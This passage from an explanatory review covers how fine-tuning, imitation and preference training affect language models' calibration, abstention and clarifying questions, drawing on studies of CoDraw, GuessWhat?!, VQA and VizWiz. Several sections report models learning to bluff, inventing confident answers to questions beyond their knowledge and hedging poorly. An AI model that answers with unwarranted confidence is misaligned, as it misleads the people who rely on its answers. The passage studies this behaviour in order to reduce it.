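Here $\eta$ is the size of the training step and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the patterns for the two places. Training the model to answer that Bergadena is in Greece shifts its answer for Milan towards Greece because their patterns overlap. If an identifier replaces Bergadena, the other factors are just as large, but the overlap is smaller, so the answer for Milan shifts less. The model gives the wrong country for Milan once another country's score exceeds Italy's.

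The total disturbance depends on the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old fact. This formula gives the right order for the four kinds of name, but it fails if the measured similarities are used as the overlaps. A million identifiers with a similarity of 0.45 would total at least 200,000, while 10,000 invented names could not exceed 10,000. Yet the identifiers caused less forgetting, so the overlap that matters is probably much smaller for them than the measured similarity. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative and claim only that it predicts orderings.

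### Learning new facts without losing old ones

If interference causes the forgetting, developers may be able to prevent it without giving up the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues used a form of self-distillation. Unlike the teachers in the earlier experiments on self-distillation, theirs had no additional information. It was a frozen copy of the model, saved after one pass through the known facts. The model then trained on all the facts with the loss

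$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$$

The second term penalises the model for moving its predictions away from the teacher's. It reduced the loss of accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Keeping the weights close to their earlier values barely helped. In the experiment with invented places, matching the teacher on only the 76 most likely tokens at each position was also enough, but matching it on 76 random tokens had no effect. The penalty apparently worked by preserving the model's ranking of plausible answers.

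Another remedy is to prevent the model from learning new facts. When the researchers updated only the attention layers, which move information between words, the model learned the format but just 1% of the unknown facts. It kept 93% accuracy on the test of known facts. This suits a developer who wants to change how a model replies but does not need to add knowledge.

Both remedies also helped in more ordinary fine-tuning, where the problem was smaller. The researchers trained the Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions with machine-written replies, and tested it on 229 facts it had known well. With standard fine-tuning, accuracy rose from about 82% to a peak of 87%, then fell to 80%. It ended at 85% with self-distillation and 86% with attention-only training. The net drop under standard fine-tuning was about six questions, so the large drops in the made-up-city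 experiments are a poor guide to the effect of typical instruction data.

### What the made-up cities leave untested

Kaplan and colleagues are right that copied behaviour alone cannot explain why name-like places caused so much more forgetting than identifiers. But their experiments do not show whether the model also learned to invent answers. The model had once answered every test question correctly, so "I don't know" would have counted as a mistake. A model could get a perfect score on this test and still invent an answer to every question outside its knowledge.

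The missing test could be run on the model that learned a million identifiers, by asking it about an identifier that was not in its training data and letting it decline to answer. Kang's results suggest that it would name a country, because all its unfamiliar examples had a country as the answer. If so, the model would have learned to make up answers with almost no forgetting, and the two faults would have separate causes.

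Self-distillation may reduce the interference with what the model already knows, but not the bluffing. In Kaplan's main experiment, the teacher had itself learned from examples that all contained answers. Keeping the model close to that teacher protects its existing knowledge but doesn't teach it to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Relabelling the unknown examples with "I don't know" addresses the bluffing directly, and it also removes the new facts whose learning causes the interference.

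### Copying the answers of a stronger model

Developers have often taken example answers from a stronger model, which almost guarantees that some go beyond what the model being trained knows. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) describes public models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's replies. Human raters at first judged them competitive with ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that the models had closed little of the gap on tasks the replies did not cover well. They had picked up ChatGPT's style better than its factual accuracy.

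The result shows why a confident, well-organised reply is weak evidence of knowledge in a model trained this way. It does not mean that a student model can never learn facts from a teacher, and the models tested were small by later standards.

### How much of a chatbot's overconfidence comes from imitation

A 2026 comparison shows how far finished chat models have moved from the base models they came from. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU. They ran the instruction-tuned versions both as plain text predictors and with the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking in a conversation. The averages over the six models, using token probabilities as the confidence, were:

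| | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Instruction-tuned, without chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Instruction-tuned, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1 points, and the chat template added another 2.7 points of calibration error. The effect of tuning on calibration varied widely between models. Without the template, calibration error rose only from 0.057 to 0.080 for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.062 to 0.384 for Gemma 3 4B. Much must therefore depend on how each developer does the tuning.

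The researchers also asked the models directly how likely each of the four options was to be correct. When the models had to give a percentage, the average calibration error was 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for instruction-tuned ones with the chat template. Later training made the models' stated confidence less well calibrated, but calibration was already poor in the base models, which had mostly learned to predict text.

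The extra confidence that instruction-tuned models have in their own replies, mentioned earlier, averaged 16 points when measured by the probability of "True" and 27 points when measured by verbal ratings such as "high" or "low". Possibly, models learn to treat text in the assistant's position as reliable because the assistant's replies in fine-tuning examples are nearly always right. That would be a case of the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, but the experiment does not test what causes the extra confidence.

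Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues could not determine how much of the damage is due to imitation, because they compared only the models before and after instruction tuning, which usually combines supervised fine-tuning with training on human preferences. Earlier work that they review suggests that both stages may contribute. Zhu and colleagues (2023) blamed instruction tuning and machine-generated training data. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often score confident replies higher whether or not they are right, and Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that preference training can concentrate probability on one answer at the expense of others that may be correct.

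In the Mistral comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, calibration was clearly worse only after preference tuning, which suggests that this stage causes much of the miscalibration. But miscalibration is only part of the problem that Schulman and Goldberg described. Supervised fine-tuning could leave a model's probabilities well calibrated and still teach it to answer every question, as the trivia model learned to do when all its examples had answers. To measure how much each stage contributes to bluffing, researchers would need to save a model after every stage and ask each saved version the same questions, known and unknown, with a real option to decline.

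## Dialogue systems that copy when people hedge and ask questions

People in conversation hedge when they are unsure and ask questions when an instruction is unclear. Training data drawn from conversation therefore includes examples of both, unlike fine-tuning data that contains only questions with answers. A system trained on conversation still has to learn when to hedge or ask, and the people it copies did so based on their own knowledge.

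### What one chatbot's hedges were worth

Facebook trained the chatbot BlenderBot on 1.5 billion examples from the discussion site Reddit and then on conversations collected for the purpose. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) asked BlenderBot thousands of trivia questions that it had to answer from memory. Annotators judged whether each reply was right and how confident it sounded.

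The chatbot's wording was badly calibrated, but it helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. The chatbot got only 4.8% of the questions right, but it answered 29% of them in a confident tone, and about 14% of those confident answers were right. These figures imply that only about 1% of its other replies were right, so confident replies were more than ten times as likely to be right. Part of this difference arises because many of the hedged replies offered no answer. The chatbot's settings also required at least 20 tokens per reply, which ruled out a plain "I don't know".

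Mielke and colleagues then trained a predictor to estimate the chance that a reply was right, using the chatbot's internal activity as it read the question and wrote the answer. The predictor's calibration error was only 0.018, but predicting 4.8% for every reply would also have given an error near zero. The predictor's log loss was 0.165, compared with about 0.19 for the constant prediction, so it had learned something about which answers were right.

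The predictor's success is weak evidence of self-knowledge in the chatbot. A separate language model that saw only the words, not the chatbot's internal activity, did about as well, with a log loss of 0.164. Some kinds of question, such as those beginning with "who" or "which", were hard for the chatbot, and an outside observer could learn this from its record of right and wrong answers.

To control the wording, the researchers fine-tuned the chatbot to admit ignorance, sound unsure or sound confident, depending on a label. They then fine-tuned it again to change its tone while keeping its answer. Annotators judged 96% of its replies confident with the label for sounding confident, and 99% not confident with the label for sounding unsure.

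Finally, they used the predictor to choose the label, so the chatbot sounded confident only if its predicted chance of being right was above 37.5%. The share of confident answers that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, but the number of confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72 out of 3,793. Only 28 of those 72 were right, so the chatbot now hedged on most of its right answers too. The experiment still showed that developers can control a chatbot's tone separately from its answer, though finding a good enough signal to control it with was harder.

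### A drawing game that invites questions

A question to the other speaker is harder to judge than a trivia answer, which is right or wrong. CoDraw, a two-player game, lets researchers measure whether a question was worth asking. One player, the teller, sees a clip-art scene and describes it in short typed messages. The other, the drawer, cannot see the scene and rebuilds it from a gallery of 28 pieces, choosing a size, position and direction for each. The teller may look at the drawer's canvas once. The finished drawing gets a score from 0 to 5 for similarity to the original. Human pairs average about 4.2.

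If the teller writes "a tree to the left", the drawer can ask which tree or how big it is, or guess and wait for the next message. Nobody told the players to ask questions, so the records show when people chose to ask.

In *Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games*, Madureira and Schlangen (2023) went through the drawers' messages in 9,993 games and marked those that asked for more information about an instruction. They found 8,807 such clarification requests, or 11% of the drawers' messages. Nearly 60% of the games had none.

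They then trained a neural network to predict, from the conversation and the drawing so far, whether the drawer would ask a question next. They measured its success by average precision. This means they ranked all the turns by the predicted chance of a question. For each turn where the drawer did ask one, they calculated the share of question turns among all those ranked at least as high, and then they averaged these shares. If the only two questions in ten turns are ranked first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. The network scored 0.347, while a random ranking would score about 0.113, the overall share of turns with a question.

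The network seems to have done better than chance partly by learning that some drawers ask more questions than others. It scored 0.399 on a separate validation set. Its score fell by 0.087 without the drawer's own earlier messages, by 0.050 without the teller's latest instruction, and by only 0.001 without the teller's earlier messages. If the network had learned to recognise unclear instructions, removing the latest instruction should have lowered the score most.

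A better network did not solve the problem. Madureira and Schlangen (2024), in *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction*, added the gallery of available pieces, used a more modern design and trained some versions to choose drawing actions as well. Average precision for predicting when to ask was between 0.37 and 0.42 for nearly all versions. The network was better at predicting which pieces a question would be about, scoring about 0.70 to 0.75 when it was given the information that the drawer had asked.

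### How well people predict each other's questions

These scores would be easier to interpret if we knew how well people do the same task. Madureira and Schlangen (2024), in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*, gave three people 90 moments from CoDraw games and asked what they would do next. The original drawer had asked a question in half of the cases.

The three people asked questions in 36% to 85% of the cases. Their agreement averaged 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and it fell to 0.06 when the original drawers were included. They were no better than chance at predicting when the original drawers had asked a question. They averaged 0.51 on F1, a score that combines how many real questions someone predicts with how many of their predictions are right. A coin toss would have scored about 0.50 on this sample, and always predicting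 a question would have scored 0.67.

The title refers to the difference between taking part in a conversation and overhearing it. The original drawers had played the game and knew what they had understood, while the three annotators had only a record. A model trained on transcripts also has only the record. The transcripts contain just one person's response to each situation, so they don't show whether nearly everyone would have asked a question or only that player.

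This was a pilot study with three volunteers, and agreement may be higher in other kinds of conversation. Madureira and Schlangen quote a kappa of 0.48 for clarification in emotional support conversations from Shaikh and colleagues (2023), who thought even this might be too high. But if people's decisions vary as much as they did in the pilot, more data or a larger network can help a model copy them only up to a point.

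### The drawer's uncertainty and the players' questions

Predicting a person's questions is different from recognising one's own uncertainty. Testoni and Fernández (2024) compared the two in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*. They began with a drawing model that had learned from human games to place pieces but could not produce dialogue. They measured its uncertainty about which pieces to place from the scores it gave them, about size and direction from the entropy of its predictions, and about position from the disagreement among five separately trained copies.

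They then used all four measures to predict when human drawers asked questions. Average precision was 0.188, against 0.142 for a random baseline. Only uncertainty about which pieces to place helped significantly. During training, the model drawer got better at the game and less uncertain, but its uncertainty became no better at predicting people's questions.

One reason is that people often do not ask about missing information. Tellers mentioned a piece without giving its size in 2,274 opening messages. Drawers replied with a question 23% of the time, and only 27% of those questions were about size, so only about 6% of these messages led to a question about the missing size. Drawers asked about missing locations more often. When an opening message left out the location, 49% of replies contained a question, and 48% of those were about location.

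People did respond somewhat to missing information. They asked a question after 7.6% of opening messages about a single piece that gave both its size and location, and after 19.5% of those that left out the size. Testoni and Fernández identified these messages by keywords, so the percentages are approximate. The figures suggest that a question is a sign of uncertainty, but that we can't infer much about whether a player was certain when they didn't ask one.

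Madureira and Schlangen found a similar pattern in their 2024 work on drawing actions, in which they trained a network to draw without showing it which turns contained questions. They measured certainty on a scale from 0, when an action was as likely as not, to 1. The network's lowest certainty in a turn averaged 0.36 when the human drawer had asked a question and 0.53 when they had not. The difference was statistically significant, but the two groups of turns overlapped so much that certainty alone was a poor predictor of questions.

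### Asking when the model itself is uncertain

Testoni and Fernández tested whether their neural drawer produced better drawings when it asked questions based on its own uncertainty. It asked a question such as "what size is the tree?" whenever its entropy over small, medium and large passed a cut-off, and a program supplied the correct answer. They compared this with asking where human players had asked about size, and with asking where a network trained on human questions predicted a question.

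| When the drawer asks | Questions per game | Sizes right | Scene score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 76.9% | 3.31 |
| Where a human player asked about size | Under 0.9 | 77.3% | 3.31 |
| Where a network trained on human questions predicts one | Up to 1.5 | 80.1% | 3.34 |
| When its own uncertainty is high (strict cut-off) | About 1.1 | 82.4% | 3.36 |
| When its own uncertainty is high (middle cut-off) | About 2.3 | 86.0% | 3.39 |
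| When its own uncertainty is high (loose cut-off) | About 3.5 | 87.3% | 3.40 |

The drawer placed more pieces at the right size and asked fewer questions with the strict cut-off than when it followed the network trained on human questions. When Testoni and Fernández compared methods at equal numbers of questions, the network's timing was hardly better than random. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network, because it had learned when people ask any kind of question and the drawer could only ask about size. But human timing also helped less in games with at least one question, where questions raised size accuracy by 6 percentage points, compared with 10 to 11 points when the drawer used its own uncertainty.

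The drawer learned to choose sizes by copying people's drawings, and the spread of its predictions showed where it needed help. Copying people's decisions to ask was also imitation, but it showed this much less clearly. In the 100-question example, the imitator's probabilities were likewise a better guide to what it didn't know than its use of "I don't know".

The experiment was narrow because the drawer was a small network, its questions followed a template, and the answers were always correct. Versions that used larger pretrained language encoders showed the same pattern but drew worse scenes overall. Allowing questions about direction as well as size raised the best scene score to 3.46, so the benefit was not limited to one attribute.

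### Why people leave questions unasked

A model can match human questions poorly without having poor self-knowledge, because people's uncertainty isn't the only thing that affects whether they ask. Madureira and Schlangen assume that players try to keep their joint effort low. A teller may leave out a detail because answering a later question about it, if one comes, takes less work than describing everything. A drawer should ask only when the answer is worth the effort of asking.

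If $p$ is the chance that a guess is wrong, $L$ the loss from a wrong guess and $c$ the cost of a question, and if the answer would settle the matter, a player should ask when

$$p \times L > c$$

Suppose two drawers each think there is a 40% chance that their tree is the wrong size, which would lose them 0.2 points. Their expected loss from guessing is then 0.08 points. If one drawer would give up 0.05 points to avoid the effort of asking and the other would give up 0.10, the first will ask and the second will guess, even though they are equally uncertain. A model trained on equal numbers of both kinds of drawer would assign a 50% probability to a question, and knowing its own uncertainty better would not help it predict which kind it was copying.

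Drawers in CoDraw have several reasons to guess instead of asking. They can correct a mistake later, and they know the teller may look at the canvas and point it out. Paid players may settle for a drawing that is good enough, and experienced players can often guess what the teller means. Politeness could also discourage questions, though none of these experiments measured it.

The scores also suggest that it could be reasonable for people to ask so little. Moving from the strict cut-off to the loose one added about 2.5 questions per game but raised the scene score by only 0.04. The scoring had no penalty for those questions, so it favours a drawer that asks often. Human pairs scored 4.42 on the version of the score used in these experiments while averaging less than one clarification request per game. They could do well without asking more because they were much better at guessing.

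So the low match of 0.188 is not good evidence that the neural drawer misjudged its own uncertainty. The same reasoning also counts against using human questions as training data, because a model that learns from them copies choices that depend on how much effort people think a question is worth and how well they can manage without the answer.

### Deciding when to stop asking

Some systems face the opposite decision, because their task is to ask questions until they know enough. In GuessWhat?!, two players look at the same photograph, and one is secretly assigned an object in it. The other asks yes-or-no questions and then guesses the object. According to *Answerer in Questioner's Mind* (2018), the dataset contains 155,280 games, with about eight candidate objects each. The questioner sees the list of candidates only when ready to guess.

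People ask an average of 5.3 questions per game, according to *Are Current Decoding Strategies Capable of Facing the Challenges of Visual Dialogue?* (2022). Three questions would be enough for eight equally likely objects if each question halved the remaining objects, but real questions rarely do. A player who cannot see the list also may not know how many objects remain. The number of objects varies with the picture, so a system needs a way to decide when it has asked enough.

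Most early systems did not decide when to stop asking questions and guess. *Guessing State Tracking for Visual Dialogue* (2020) describes the usual approach, in which a system asks a fixed number of questions and then guesses. It keeps asking even if it is already sure of the object, and has to guess even if it has no idea. Shekhar et al. (2018), in *Ask No More*, added a component that decides after each answer whether to ask another question or guess. The resulting conversations were less repetitive and had fewer unnecessary questions.

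Other systems use their own uncertainty to decide when to stop asking questions. *Guessing State Tracking* keeps a probability for each object and updates it after every answer. It can stop when the most likely object's probability passes a threshold, or when the latest answer has barely changed the probabilities. *What's to know?* (2018) uses uncertainty both to choose questions and to decide when to stop. These rules do not require the system to copy when people stop, but they depend on accurate probabilities, so an overconfident system will stop too soon.

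A system can also ask questions for reasons other than reducing its uncertainty as fast as possible. The system in *Looking for Confirmations* (2021) works out how the other player would answer if its current guess were right, then picks the question that would best support that guess. Someone watching might take such a question as a sign of doubt, when the system is checking a guess it already favours.

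### Chat models that guess what the user meant

Large chat models have much larger training collections, from which they could in principle have learned when to ask questions. But when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it acknowledged that its models "usually guess what the user intended" when a request was ambiguous. Madureira and Schlangen suggest that the training text is a reason for this. Clarification requests make up about 4% of turns in spontaneous conversation but are rare in non-interactive text, so a model trained mostly on articles and web pages has few examples to copy.

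Research from 2022 and 2023 supported OpenAI's account. Madureira and Schlangen reviewed this work, including the study by Shaikh and colleagues, and concluded that chat models mostly do not check whether they and the user understand each other. When the models do check, their choices do not fully match people's. Some models could detect an ambiguity when asked about it but did not try to resolve it in conversation.

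Clarifying questions are still rare in newer models. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested three OpenAI models on a puzzle. A human Helper sees a pattern of four blocks and tells an AI Worker which pieces to place. The Worker cannot see the pattern and has 24 similar-looking pieces, so "the pink piece" may describe several of them. With the pieces shown as images, GPT-4.1 responded to 3.5% of instructions with a clarifying question, GPT-5.5 to 6.2% and GPT-5 to 16.7%.

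The models did have some information about their uncertainty. GPT-4.1 placed the right piece 53% of the time. Its token probabilities gave an average confidence of 97%, but when the researchers asked it separately how likely each piece was, its confidence in the piece it had placed averaged 55%. Its calibration error was 0.44 by the first measure and 0.15 by the second. Both measures separated right placements from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROC scores near 0.65.

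This uncertainty rose much more when instructions were vague than when pieces looked alike. Poelitz and colleagues rewrote the Helper's instructions at four levels, from over-detailed to vague. As the instructions became vaguer, all three models made more errors, spread their stated beliefs over more pieces and more often held back from placing anything. When the researchers kept the instructions the same and added look-alike pieces, errors rose sharply but the spread of beliefs barely changed. The model often moved its belief to a look-alike and was nearly as confident in it as it had been in the right piece. If it had hardly considered the other piece, it could not ask which of the two the Helper meant.

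GPT-5 asked the most questions and showed some sign of asking at useful moments. With images, it asked on 22% of the turns where the Worker in the original recordings had placed a wrong piece and on 11% of the turns where the Worker had been right. The difference disappeared when the researchers described the pieces in text. The other two models asked too rarely to show a pattern.

None of this isolates the effect of imitation, because all three models had also gone through reward-based training, which may itself discourage hedging. Poelitz and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues' (2024) argument that training on human preferences penalises expressions of uncertainty, even when people did not ask how sure the model was.

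### What a hedge does for the listener

Hedges matter because of what the other person does with them. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded moves by the AI Worker and asked whether they would accept each one. The Worker had chosen the right piece in only 36% of these moves. Each participant saw one version of its messages:

| What the participant saw | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
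|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% |
| Original message and the Worker's board | 30% | 65% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| Description, with hedges added to about half the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| Description, with hedges added when the model's own beliefs were spread out | 50% | 60% |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. The Worker tended to repeat the Helper's vague description, so the Helper had no way to notice a mistake. A precise description helped even without a hedge, because people could compare it with the piece they had in mind.

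Hedges helped further when the researchers used the answer key to place them only on wrong moves. They helped much less when the researchers placed them based on the model's own uncertainty. Acceptance of right moves fell from 87% to 49% when they were wrongly marked as doubtful this way, though the researchers treat this subgroup result as descriptive.

The last row is a harsh test of self-reported uncertainty. The researchers used moves from the first two puzzles in each session, where the model's stated beliefs separated right moves from wrong ones no better than chance. The hedges gave participants almost no information, since 69% of hedged moves were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. The result shows that a doubtful tone at the wrong moments can harm decisions, but it doesn't show how much people would gain from a model whose hedges matched its errors.

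## Systems that answer questions about images

In visual question answering, a system receives a photograph and a question about it, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?", and gives a short answer. Unlike the players in the drawing and guessing games, it cannot ask anything back. Early systems could not decline to answer either, and they learned from people who had been told to answer every question.

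### How the standard datasets taught systems to answer every question

For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) had online workers write three questions about each of 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes. They asked the workers to stump a "smart robot" with questions that it probably could not answer but that any person looking at the photograph could answer easily. Ten other workers then answered each question in a few words.

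The instructions required workers to give their best guess when they did not know something, such as a dog's breed, and to try to answer even if the question made no sense. Workers recorded any doubt separately by clicking "no", "maybe" or "yes" when asked whether they thought they had answered correctly. "Don't know" makes up only 0.04% of the answers about photographs, while "yes" makes up 23%.

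The system that Agrawal and colleagues trained on these answers chose from the 1,000 most common ones and had no output for the workers' doubts. It could in principle have answered "don't know", which was on the list slightly ahead of "snowboard". But if the "don't know" answers were spread evenly over the questions, then by the arithmetic of the 100-question example, "don't know" would be the most likely reply only if about 2,300 other answers were equally likely, which is more than the list contained.

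The scoring also favoured guessing. An answer got full credit if at least three of the ten workers had given it, and partial credit if one or two had. Unless workers had answered "don't know", that answer earned nothing, the same as a wrong guess. The task of stumping a robot made matters worse, because it selected questions that people could answer and a machine could not. According to the argument against imitation, this kind of knowledge gap produces false confidence.

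Many answers were right even without the picture. A version of the system that received only the question scored 50%, compared with 58% for the full system and 30% for always answering "yes". People scored 83% with the picture and 41% without it. A system that has learned how people usually answer can say that a banana is yellow whether or not it has recognized the banana, so a reader can't tell from the answer whether it did.

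Most of the later experiments used an enlarged version, VQA v2.0. It has more than 250,000 images and 1.1 million questions, again with ten answers per question, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

### Questions that do not fit the picture

One of these systems answered "fire hydrant" when asked for the capital of Argentina. In *Question Relevance in VQA*, Ray, Christie and colleagues (2016) tried to detect two kinds of irrelevant question. Non-visual questions, like the one about Argentina, do not need a picture. False-premise questions assume something the picture does not show, such as "What is the girl wearing?" when there is no girl.

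A small network given only the grammatical type of each word (pronoun, verb, noun and so on) detected non-visual questions with 92% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It worked because questions about a particular picture, such as "Does this bird fly?", have a different structure from general ones, such as "Do dogs fly?"

For false premises, the researchers paired photographs with random questions and had three workers judge whether each question applied. They then compared several detectors:

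| What the detector used | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the answering system's probabilities | 60% |
| All of the answering system's probabilities | 64% |
| Similarity between the question and a machine-written caption | 74% |
| Similarity between the question and a machine-written question about the picture | 75% |

The answering system's uncertainty was only a weak sign that something was wrong, possibly because the words of a question can suggest a likely answer whether or not the girl is in the picture. Comparing the question with a description of the picture worked better and did not use the answering system.

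Ray and colleagues showed people two systems' replies to 120 questions, most of them irrelevant to the image. One system always answered, while the other first checked whether the question was relevant and could object if it wasn't. People found the second system more intelligent, reasonable and human-like 66% of the time, and the first 2% of the time. This preference is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because whether there is a girl in the picture doesn't depend on the system, just as the questions in SelfAware are unanswerable for every model.

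### What an "unanswerable" label describes

Blind people who photograph something and ask about it cannot check whether the picture shows what they need. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset of 31,173 such questions from a phone app that had been in use since 2011. Users took a photograph and recorded a spoken question, such as "When is the expiration date?" The researchers asked ten sighted workers to answer each question. Workers could reply "unsuitable image" if the photograph was too poor, or "unanswerable" if it did not contain the answer. For 28.6% of the questions, at least half the workers gave one of these two replies.

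Three systems trained on VQA v2.0 had an overall accuracy of about 14% on VizWiz, and were right on only 6 to 7% of the unanswerable questions. After further training on VizWiz, they were right on 77 to 78% of the unanswerable questions, and their overall accuracy rose to about 47%. The unanswerable questions account for about three quarters of the overall gain. Imitation can therefore teach a system to decline to answer when the demonstrators decline often enough.

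But the systems had learned to recognize when sighted people could not answer, which depends mostly on the photograph. Gurari and colleagues trained separate programs to rank questions by how likely they were to be unanswerable. A program given only the photograph had an average precision of 0.64, compared with about 0.3 for a random ranking. Adding the question raised this to 0.72. A program could therefore predict much of the label from the photograph alone, without trying to answer the question.

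The "unanswerable" label also did not cover many of the systems' own limits. The retrained systems were still right less than 30% of the time on the largest group of answerable questions, those whose answers were neither numbers nor "yes" or "no". They had trouble reading text, for example. A sighted worker can read cooking directions in a sharp photograph and will write down the answer, so the training data does not label the question "unanswerable" even when a system cannot read the directions.

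The label is still useful because blur and bad lighting make photographs hard to read for both people and machines. Shared difficulties like these make imitation work better than the 100-question example suggests. But a system needs information about its own mistakes to predict when it is likely to misread a good photograph.

### Declining when the system is likely to be wrong

Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, gave four existing systems the option to abstain. Each system still produced an answer, but a second component estimated how likely the answer was to be right and withheld it if the estimate fell below a threshold. The researchers compared three kinds of estimate:

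- The first was the raw probability that the system gave to its chosen answer, which came directly from training on people's answers.
- For the second, they recalibrated the probabilities by rescaling the score of each possible answer separately. Scaling all the scores by the same amount, a common way to recalibrate, would not have changed which questions the system declined.
- The third came from a small network called the Selector, which learned to predict the accuracy of the system's answers. As input it received the system's internal representations of the picture, the question and the two combined, along with the answer probabilities.

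The researchers trained the second and third on questions that the answering systems had not learned from. They set aside 86,000 questions for this purpose, and tested the results on another 106,000. The most accurate system, CLIP-ViL, scored 70% when it answered everything. The table gives its coverage, the share of questions it could answer while keeping its error rate within a limit:

| Estimate of being right | 1% error | 5% error | 10% error | 20% error |
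|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 6.8% | 34.1% | 54.0% | 82.3% |
| Recalibrated probability | 12.4% | 36.0% | 54.0% | 82.5% |
| Selector | 15.7% | 37.9% | 55.8% | 82.7% |
| Perfect knowledge of its own errors | 65.7% | 71.9% | 77.8% | 87.5% |

The raw probabilities did almost as well as perfect self-knowledge when the error limit was 20%, but at a 1% limit they let the system answer only a tenth as many questions as perfect self-knowledge would have. Training on people's answers had made CLIP-ViL's confidence a rough guide to which answers to doubt, but enough wrong answers had high confidence to make it nearly useless when the error limit was strict. The Selector more than doubled coverage at the 1% limit, though most of the gap to perfect self-knowledge remained.

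A more accurate system was not always better at identifying which questions it could answer correctly. ViLBERT was 2.5 percentage points less accurate than CLIP-ViL, but using raw probabilities, it answered slightly more questions at the 1% error limit, 7.5% against 6.8%. The researchers also tried adding the Selector's training questions to the answering system's own training data. This raised the system's accuracy, but it still answered fewer questions at low error rates using its raw probabilities than it did with a Selector. The extra questions were therefore more useful for training a Selector on the system's mistakes than as further examples for the system to imitate.

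The Selector depended on information about how the picture and the question fitted together. In a separate comparison, a version given only the picture could answer no questions at the 1% limit, one given only the question could answer 0.02%, and one given the system's combined representation of the two could answer 13.3%. In VizWiz, by contrast, the photograph alone was a good predictor of whether people would call a question unanswerable, which is a different task from predicting when a particular system will be wrong.

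The raw probabilities are also less reliable when a system splits its probability between synonyms, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", and the Selector could learn to correct for this. Training the Selector on how closely answers agreed with those of the ten workers also helped. When the researchers trained it only to tell right answers from wrong ones, its coverage at the 1% limit fell from 12.9% to 6.5%.

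### A penalty for wrong answers

Coverage at a fixed error rate assumes that a developer knows which error rate is acceptable. Whitehead and colleagues also proposed a score for cases where it is easier to say how much a mistake costs. If $\text{Acc}(x)$ is the usual credit for the answer to question $x$, and $c$ is the penalty for an entirely wrong answer, the score is

$$\Phi_c(x) = \begin{cases} \text{Acc}(x) & \text{if the system answers and earns any credit} \\ -c & \text{if it answers and earns none} \\ 0 & \text{if it abstains} \end{cases}$$

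With a penalty of 1 and no partial credit, the average is the effective reliability described earlier. If an answer is either fully right, with probability $p$, or fully wrong, answering is worth more than abstaining when $p - c(1-p) > 0$, or

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

A system should then answer when it is more than 50% sure for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. In the experiment, the researchers chose the thresholds by trying them out on 22,000 further questions. CLIP-ViL's scores, in points per 100 questions, were:

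| Penalty for a wrong answer | Always answers | Raw probability | Selector | Share answered with Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.7 | 54.8 | 55.5 | 79% |
| 10 | −153 | 21.9 | 25.9 | 40% |
| 100 | −2,163 | 2.8 | 8.0 | 11% |

A system that abstained only when it was entirely wrong would score 70 in every row. Even a penalty of 1 puts the always-answering system behind both alternatives, although it had seemed the natural design under the standard scoring. Mistakes in the workers' answers could distort the results when the penalty is 100, so the researchers checked by hand the replies that had received that penalty. Most were wrong, and correcting the rest did not change the ranking.

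### Choosing questions by what the system would learn

The Selector used a system's record of mistakes to decide when to answer. *Learning by Asking Questions* (Misra, Girshick and colleagues, 2017) used a similar record to decide what a system should learn next. The system started with 70,000 example questions and answers about CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. After that, it received only pictures and had to generate its own questions, which a program answered.

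For each picture, the system proposed 50 questions and picked the one on which it expected to improve fastest. It kept track of $s_t(a)$, its accuracy at step $t$ on questions with answer $a$. The value of a question $q$ about a picture $I$ was

$$h(q) = \sum_a v(a \mid I, q)\,\frac{s_t(a) - s_{t-20}(a)}{s_t(a)}$$

where $v(a \mid I, q)$ is the probability the system gives to answer $a$. Suppose its accuracy on questions with the answer "red" has risen from 40% to 50% over the last 20 steps, while its accuracy on questions with the answer "7" has stayed at 10%. A question that it thinks is 90% likely to have the answer "red" then scores about 0.18, and one that it expects to have the answer "7" scores close to zero. One time in ten, the system instead picked a question at random.

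The system began with colours, moved on to shapes and sizes, and reached counting late, although nobody had programmed this order. The share of its questions that made no sense for the picture fell from 25% to 5%. One type of network needed 40% fewer examples to match the accuracy it reached with the full CLEVR question set.

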